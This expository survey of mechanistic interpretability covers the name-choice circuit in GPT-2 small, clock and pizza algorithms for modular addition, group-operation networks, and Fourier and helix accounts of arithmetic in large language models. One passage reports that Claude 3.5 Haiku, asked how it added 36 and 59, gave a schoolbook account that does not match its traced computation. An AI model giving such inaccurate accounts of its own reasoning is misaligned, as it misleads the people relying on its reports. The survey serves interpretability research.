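Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause made the full GPT-2 small model prefer the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence named the subject instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Repeating the right name therefore makes errors more likely, as the rule suggests, but the model still prefers the right name about three quarters of the time.

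Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts.

| Occurrences of the right name | Gap, full model | Gap, circuit | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which ablates everything outside the circuit. The published circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at S2, so under ablation these heads can still signal that "John" has occurred before, but not that "Mary" has too. The S-inhibition heads then always suppress "John", as they should. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary", and the name movers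 distinguish less clearly between the two names.

They then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. Both new circuits contained every head of the original and mainly added connections from the extra name tokens. The overlap in connections was 92 per cent with two occurrences of the right name and 85 per cent with three. This partly answers the objection that the circuit fits only a few templates, since the model still uses the same heads. But the three-step rule does not describe what these heads do on the altered prompts, and it is still unclear how the full model usually finds the right name when both names have occurred twice.

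### The choice of ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test, including what to remove, what to replace it with and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compare made all the same choices. Wang and colleagues used connections between heads to find the circuit but whole heads to test it. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit, the choice between the two greatly affected the score.

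The replacement value also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts from the same template with three different names. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the 26 heads with this method and two others. It counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. Its faithfulness score is 1 for the full model and 0 for an empty circuit.

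| Replacement value | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Value from one other prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constant learned to match the model | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

### Reproducing the model's errors

A more serious problem than the choice of method is that the 26 heads reproduce almost none of GPT-2 small's errors, as the last column of the table shows. The model chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it more than 99 per cent of the time and explain none of its errors. Circuits from three automated search methods also did badly, reproducing between 11.4 and 41.7 per cent of errors when Zhang and colleagues used averages as the replacement. The best of these circuits needed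 6,498 connections.

Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally unsure, and agreement was still lower on the errors in every test of the name task. The gap therefore doesn't seem to be due only to errors being narrow decisions that any small inaccuracy could reverse. A shortage of errors for the search methods to learn from may explain part of it. When one search gave errors half of the total weight, agreement on them rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

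Zhang and colleagues got better results by searching for heads, each at a particular token position, that would help the 26-head circuit reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 of these head–position pairs and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors, up from 14.2 per cent for the original circuit, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the subject, by an amount that gave the same agreement on correct answers, reproduced 20.4 per cent. So most of the errors that the original circuit failed to reproduce depend on particular parts of the model that it leaves out.

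Zhang and colleagues then examined the 137 errors that the enlarged circuit had gained. In many of them, the object being given affected the choice of name. When they replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what the word "snack" would have produced there, the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts partly through the S-inhibition heads, although objects play no part in the three-step rule. A second, smaller group of errors arose because five heads in the first layer changed how the right name was represented, so the name movers attended to it less. Reintroducing this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

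Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object matters. On 300 prompts with eight different objects, GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The effect appeared in all five random samples of prompts, with failure rates for "the keys" between 75.0 and 93.3 per cent. But they let the model continue the text freely and counted any first word except the right name as a failure, even a word like "the". This explains their overall accuracy of only 79.7 per cent, and means "the keys" may not make the model choose the wrong name.

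Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for the cause of the failures on "keys" prompts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. The feature most strongly associated with failure normally responds to text about cryptographic keys, which suggested that GPT-2 had confused two meanings of the word. But when they removed this feature, accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent.

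## Modular addition in small networks

Researchers have come much closer to fully explaining how small networks do modular addition than how GPT-2 small chooses the right name, much of which is still unexplained. This is partly because they can check a proposed modular addition algorithm on every possible input.

Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. With p = 113 there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a network could memorize the answers in its training data.

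### Grokking

Small networks often memorize the answers first and learn to add much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that someone discovered it after going on holiday without stopping a training run.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The network read "a b =" and had to predict a + b modulo 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the pairs and had memorized them after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent.

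Grokking depended on weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, or on a similar constraint. Without one, the networks never generalized. Grokking also depended on the amount of data, since with enough training pairs the training and test losses fell together.

### Addition as rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues read from the weights places numbers on a circle. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The number n then sits at the angle wn. Adding p to n turns the angle through k full circles, back to the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The calculation has three steps:

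1. The embedding represents a and b by the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values with the identities

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. Step 3 needs only fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies the sines and cosines of one input by those of the other. Attention can do this because a head multiplies its attention weights by its values. In two of the four heads, the attention weights and the values were waves of the same frequency, so their product contained terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The other two heads mainly made the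 embeddings larger.

If p = 5 and k = 1, each unit is a turn of 72°, so a = 3 is at 216° and b = 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144°, the angle of the number 2.

| Candidate c | a + b − c | Angle after full turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

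The right answer leads by 0.69, whereas a single frequency with p = 113 gives it a lead of only about 0.0015, because the nearest wrong answer on the circle is 3.2° away. Choosing another k gives the same small lead and only changes which wrong answers come close. At k = 14, for example, answers that are off by 8 score 0.998.

Adding the scores for several frequencies solves this. Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. At k = 35, a candidate that is off by 8 scores −0.990, which cancels its high score at k = 14. Candidates that are off by 16 score well at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but their score at k = 52 is negative.

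### Evidence for the algorithm

The network's embedding had noticeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of them: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

Periodic embeddings alone would be weak evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studies similar periodicity in pretrained language models, proves that embeddings can have a strong component with period T even if no linear classifier can distinguish the remainders modulo T much better than chance. Nanda and colleagues had further evidence from ablations, which test whether the network uses the waves. The MLP layer affects the logits almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.

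| Change to the network | Test loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP output | 5.27 |

Without these directions, the network does worse than assigning every answer the same probability, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing everything else slightly improves the network's performance. Four more training runs produced the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies varied between runs.

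Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues use two measures to examine what happened in training before test accuracy rose. Restricted loss is the loss when only the final network's key frequencies are kept in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it is low as long as the network relies on memorized answers.

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
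|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the middle period, the network gradually came to use rotation on the training pairs, but its test loss did not reflect the change. The memorized answers were still in the weights and interfered with the network's output on new pairs. Weight decay then removed them because the rotation circuit produces the same answers with smaller weights. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore marks the end of a gradual change. The measures are limited as a warning signal because they rely on frequencies taken from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues describe a variant that tries all 56 frequencies, but they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

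### The pizza algorithm

A network can also add on a circle without multiplying its inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm described above the "clock" and reports another, the "pizza", in a transformer trained on addition modulo 59 with its attention weights fixed to be constant.

The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the points for a and b. The midpoint is

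cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas nearest these lines look like pizza slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

To find the right slice, the network has to double the midpoint's angle and ignore which side of the centre it lies on. Absolute values can do both, because

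|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

with an error of at most about 0.17. MLP neurons can easily produce absolute values. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Applying the approximation once to the midpoint and once to the midpoint turned by 45° gives cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), each multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. (Trained networks use a more complicated version with more terms.) The last step is the same as in the clock, and the score is

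|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings as vectors, a linear operation, while the clock algorithm adds their angles, a nonlinear one.

The extra factor makes the pizza's confidence depend on how far apart a and b are. With p = 5 and k = 1, these pairs all have the sum 2:

| Pair | Angle between the points | Clock score for c = 2 | Pizza score for c = 2 |
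|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | 72° | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0, 2 | 144° | 1 | 0.31 |

If the points were exactly opposite, their midpoint would be the centre, which lies on every line. This can't happen when p is odd, but the midpoint of a nearly opposite pair is close to the centre. The pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that a pair nearly opposite on one is closer together on another. It was right on 32.8 per cent of inputs with one circle in its embedding and on 91.4 per cent with three. A clock network with three circles was right on every input.

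Zhong and colleagues use two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as expected in the pizza algorithm. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the responses should be the same. Their similarity was 99 per cent in the constant-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

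Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary. The clock algorithm appeared when attention was above a threshold strength and the pizza algorithm when it was below. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles, and many used neither in a recognizable form. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and about 12 per cent or less of those with two to four layers did. In some of the other networks, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

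Neither the task nor perfect accuracy determines which algorithm a network learns. Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the neurons in both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, a number's remainders on division by 3 and by 5 identify it among the numbers from 0 to 14. A prime p can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one. This describes what the clock and the pizza have in common, but they still combine a and b in measurably different ways.

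### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine according to certain rules. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two of them means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a representation ρ, which assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its MLP layer, and gives each candidate c the score

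tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock's score is a special case. In a network trained on S5, the scores from two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits.

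In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Nearly all neurons sorted the rearrangements into cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1".

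Suppose that the rearrangement carried out first moves the object in place 5 to place j, and the second moves the object in place m to place 1. Together they move the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when j = m. In their account, one neuron receives 2(j − 3) from the first rearrangement and −2(m − 3) from the second, for a total of 2(j − m), so it is active only when j is greater than m. A partner neuron with the signs reversed is active only when j is smaller than m. If either neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that moves the object in place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such pairs of starting and ending places, and together they identify the answer.

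Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of what the neurons receive from one rearrangement reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the sign for both rearrangements left it unchanged. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what the pair computed, lowered the loss, a result they consider hard to explain by matrix multiplication. They also proved that, for the cosets they observed, the number containing both the true answer and a candidate correlates with the trace. Researchers therefore can't use the logits to decide between the two accounts.

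Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. In their account, a network uses a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices merely permute. For the main representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. With inputs x and y, the score of a candidate z is

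−Σ uᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) v × ReLU(qᵀ(u − v))

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors u and v from the set, and q is a fixed vector. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity and the first factor is uᵀv. This is positive only when u = v, where the ReLU factor is zero. When u and v differ, uᵀv is negative, so the minus sign in front makes these pairs raise the score. If z is wrong, the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ maps some vectors v to different vectors u, and those pairs lower the score.

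This account also explains why the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same dimension. The circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors. The common representation has a set of five vectors, so it needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the rarer one has ten vectors and needs 100.

### Proving how accurate a network is

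Wu and colleagues then asked whether each explanation is complete enough to prove that a network is accurate. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and an explanation and return a percentage of inputs on which the network is certain to be right. A false explanation can lower this figure but can't raise it above the true accuracy. The programs

1. build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly;
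2. calculate how far its right answer leads every wrong one;
3. calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones;
4. count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

Trying every input gives a network's exact accuracy without requiring an explanation of how it works. A good explanation should give nearly the same figure with less computation. In Wu and colleagues' account, the score for answer z on inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the correct answer leads by the same margin on every input, and one run of the idealized network is enough to find that margin. They tested 100 networks trained on S5.

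| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Account of Wu and colleagues, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Same account, the 55 networks with no visible departure from it | 91.7% | |
| Coset account | 0% | |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent because it was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the other half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of vectors or a q that changed from pair to pair. Every network had the properties that both earlier teams reported, so checking for those properties alone would not have revealed that some networks worked differently.

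Interventions had not revealed it either. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests of Stander's team on a network that the coset account can't fit, the results were in the same direction as the original ones. A high guarantee is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because it covers every input and doesn't depend on the choice of ablation method. A guarantee of zero is much less informative. The coset account is partly right, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof.

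The method also works for small networks that do modular addition. Wu and colleagues report that Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the ReLU neurons in these networks approximate an integral, much like estimating the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips. This let them calculate limits on a network's error in time proportional to the network's size. The time saved matters little for networks this small, because trying every input takes seconds. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a guarantee about all of them would have to come from an explanation of how the model works.

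## Arithmetic in large language models

The small networks learned only to add modulo a fixed number, so their answers wrapped around. A pretrained language model has to give the whole sum, but a circle with period 10 puts 5, 15 and 95 at the same point. A circle with a period long enough to separate them puts neighbouring numbers very close together. The small networks solved this problem by using several frequencies. If large models add by rotation, they need several circles, or circles combined with an estimate of the answer's size.

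### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7 per cent of new questions correctly. They used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the predictions were seldom right but often within 10 of the correct answer, so the model seems to approximate the answer and then refine it.

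A Fourier transform rewrites the logits that each layer's output gives to the number tokens as a sum of waves with different periods. Among the short-period waves, only those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The MLP layers also had strong long-period waves, which the attention layers lacked.

For 15 + 93, MLP layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers. A wave with period 5 peaks at 103, 108 and 113, and the only even numbers at its peaks are those ending in 8. A wave with period 520 is too broad to peak exactly at 108, but it only has to favour 108 over 98 and 118. The five largest waves in the final logits were enough to pick out 108.

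Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs these waves by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. The table gives the accuracy after each change, with short waves defined as those with a period of about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore supply most of the information about size. Attention layers supply much of the information about remainders, but MLP layers must supply some too, since removing short waves from both does far more damage than removing them from attention alone. The errors fit this division. Removing long waves from the MLP layers produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit, while removing short waves from the attention layers produced answers that were off by less than 6.

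Pretraining helped the model learn this method. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the task from scratch, it reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, showed no prominent short waves, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54 per cent from scratch, but 100 per cent in all five runs when they gave it a pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed. Pretraining on text evidently gives the embeddings a structure that makes exact addition easier to learn.

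Fine-tuning could still have changed how GPT-2 XL adds, so Zhou and colleagues also tested two models they did not retrain, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). They gave each model four worked examples and found similar waves in both. About 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were all the errors made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weaker evidence because the researchers couldn't inspect those models, and any method that gets the last digit right will produce such errors.

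### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another on a single prompt. When the model adds two numbers, one path estimates the size of the answer and another finds its last digit.

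| Path | What it uses | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | a number near 36 and a number near 60 | the sum is roughly 92, say between 88 and 97 |
| Last digit | a 6 and a 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

Only 95 satisfies both conditions. The exact limits in the table are illustrative, but the estimate has to be about this precise, because a range of ten consecutive numbers contains exactly one that ends in 5, and a wider range can contain two.

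Neither path carries a 1. The size path doesn't need to, because it estimates the whole sum at once. The schoolbook method adds the tens digits separately, so without the carry it would add 3 + 5 to get 8 tens and answer 85.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This doesn't match the computation they traced. A model can learn from text how people explain addition, whether or not it adds that way itself, so its description is weak evidence about the circuit.

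### Numbers on a helix

The waves in GPT-2 XL's logits show what the layers contribute to the answer, but not how the model represents the numbers it adds. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent these numbers. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

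They propose that the residual stream at a number's token contains the number's position on several circles and also on a straight line. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. For a number a, the representation is

h(a) = C B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted separately for each layer, places these values in the residual stream. They chose the three short periods because those waves were strong in GPT-J, and 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

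With this representation, a model could add by adding angles, as in the clock algorithm from the small networks. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum after full turns | Possible answers up to 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers that end in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

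The straight line can then separate 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and ran the model on the changed sum. At that number's token, they replaced the residual stream with the helix's fitted value for the original number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer, and compared the helix with other nine-value summaries. The table gives the effect at the best layer.

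| Replacement value | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 | a divided by 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual residual stream | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, and one fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still worked for the rest, so the helix doesn't work simply because it is flexible enough to fit anything. For multiplication and division, the helix does worse than the directions with the most variation, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

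Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of a + b there.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits for the answer.

Restoring 20 of the 448 attention heads produced 84 per cent of the effect of restoring all of them, and restoring 11 of the 28 MLP layers produced 95 per cent of the effect of restoring all 28. At some layers, the nine-value helix of a + b described the last token's residual stream better than the 27 directions with the most variation did.

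How the models combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the MLP layers use the same trigonometric identities as the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate this computation. The pizza algorithm also starts with circles for a and b and ends with scores that depend on the angle of a + b, so the paper's results are stronger evidence for addition on circles than for the clock algorithm in particular. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, which suggests that Llama uses additional methods.

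The circles make up for the straight line's lack of precision. In GPT-J, a line fits the numbers from 0 to 99 almost perfectly (R² = 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit). Yet when Kantamneni and Tegmark used only this line, adding points on it and taking the nearest number, they got fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent.

They also help explain GPT-J's errors. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. The strongest wave in the final logits usually had period 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the answer also scored well. The logits also tended to be higher for smaller numbers, which explains why answers were more often too low than too high. Failure to carry was probably not the main cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added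 up to more than 10.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied all four basic operations in Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

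Nikankin and colleagues plotted these neurons' activity for different pairs of numbers and found that many follow a narrow rule, or heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a range of values of one input, or to a remainder.

Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule can. For 226 − 68, one neuron might promote results from 150 to 180, another results from 140 to 160, and a third results that end in 8. All three would promote 158, but only two would promote each of 148, 168 and 178. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no particular order. They conclude that these rules are the main source of correct answers, even early in training, and that the models neither follow a robust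 algorithm nor memorize each answer.

The researchers matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. This figure depends on their matching method. They drew up the types by looking at the neurons' activity and counted a neuron as following a rule if more than 60 per cent of the relevant prompts overlapped. A neuron can meet this threshold and still do something the rule doesn't describe.

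The heuristic and Fourier accounts can describe the same behaviour in a single neuron. A neuron that favours numbers ending in 8 produces a wave with period 10, and one that favours a wide range of numbers resembles one peak of a long wave. This overlap does little to show which account is right, because enough waves can add up to any pattern. The Fourier account makes the stronger claim that a few fixed periods are enough. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons with a linear term and waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. When these descriptions replaced the real values, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance, so they capture most but not all of what these neurons do.

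The accounts differ more in what they imply about how neurons work together. If the rules are independent, each neuron adds its own support for certain answers. If the model adds on circles, neurons with the same period should combine to give the angle of the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but consider them only one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the important neurons in Llama 3 look different from those they found in GPT-J.

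### Months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later showed how narrow rules and circles can belong to one mechanism. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months on a circle, but Llama-3.1-8B does not answer by moving six steps around it.

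Feucht and colleagues located this step by finding a small part of the residual stream that carries a variable, such as the starting month. If that part does carry the starting month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Copying worked almost every time just before the layer 18 MLP, but the success rate on month problems was about 80 percentage points lower just after it. The answer became available at the same point. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums showed a similar pattern, although the model had already partly combined the two numbers in ordinary sums before this layer. A circle for the resulting month, weekday or hour did not appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the answer.

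They then exchanged values between ordinary sums and questions about months. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a months question usually produced "February". Copying from the August question into a sum made the model output 14 or sometimes 114. Over 60 per cent of these exchanges gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none gave a month. The model also distinguished 3 from 15 at this stage, although both lead to March.

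This explains some of its mistakes. For example, Llama answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but copying its internal result into a sum can reveal the correct total of 30. Llama had found the right total in 63 per cent of these tests on months questions it got wrong. It had trouble converting the total to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

The addition at layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of the layer's total. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period. No group has a period of 12, as the months do, or 7, as the weekdays do.

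Each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own. Llama's MLP neurons multiply two values, each computed with separate weights. In one period-5 neuron, for questions about hours, the first value responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. The neuron therefore covers a narrow case, such as 15:00 plus six hours. Other period-5 neurons cover other cases, and their outputs add up to a vector that points to the correct remainder on the circle. Feucht and colleagues show such vectors for 18 + 4 on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20.

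This is good evidence that the two accounts are compatible, at least in this layer. The narrow rules describe individual neurons, and the Fourier account describes what the neurons compute together. The multiplication inside each neuron could also perform the computation that the clock algorithm requires, since it can combine a wave in one number with a wave in the other. However, Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons follow the exact trigonometric identities.

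The range neurons of Nikankin and colleagues may act later, after the sum has been computed. One of these neurons, which favours results from 150 to 180, is in layer 24 of a closely related model, where it could help turn the finished sum into logits, as the late MLP layers do in GPT-J. A direct test would classify the same neurons by both methods on the same prompts. Beckmann and Queloz argue that simple heuristics and more general mechanisms coexist within a single language model.

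The circles don't fully control the answer. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answer to "four months after March" from July to June by setting the angles for 7 to those for 6, but only after making the new signal ten times as strong as the original. Their detailed results come from only one model.

Llama, like the small networks, uses periodic coordinates to add. The small networks find a remainder directly with arbitrary frequencies, but Llama computes an ordinary sum with periods that suit decimal numbers, even when the question is about a cycle of 12 months. Llama can't reliably do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

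### Similar representations with different uses

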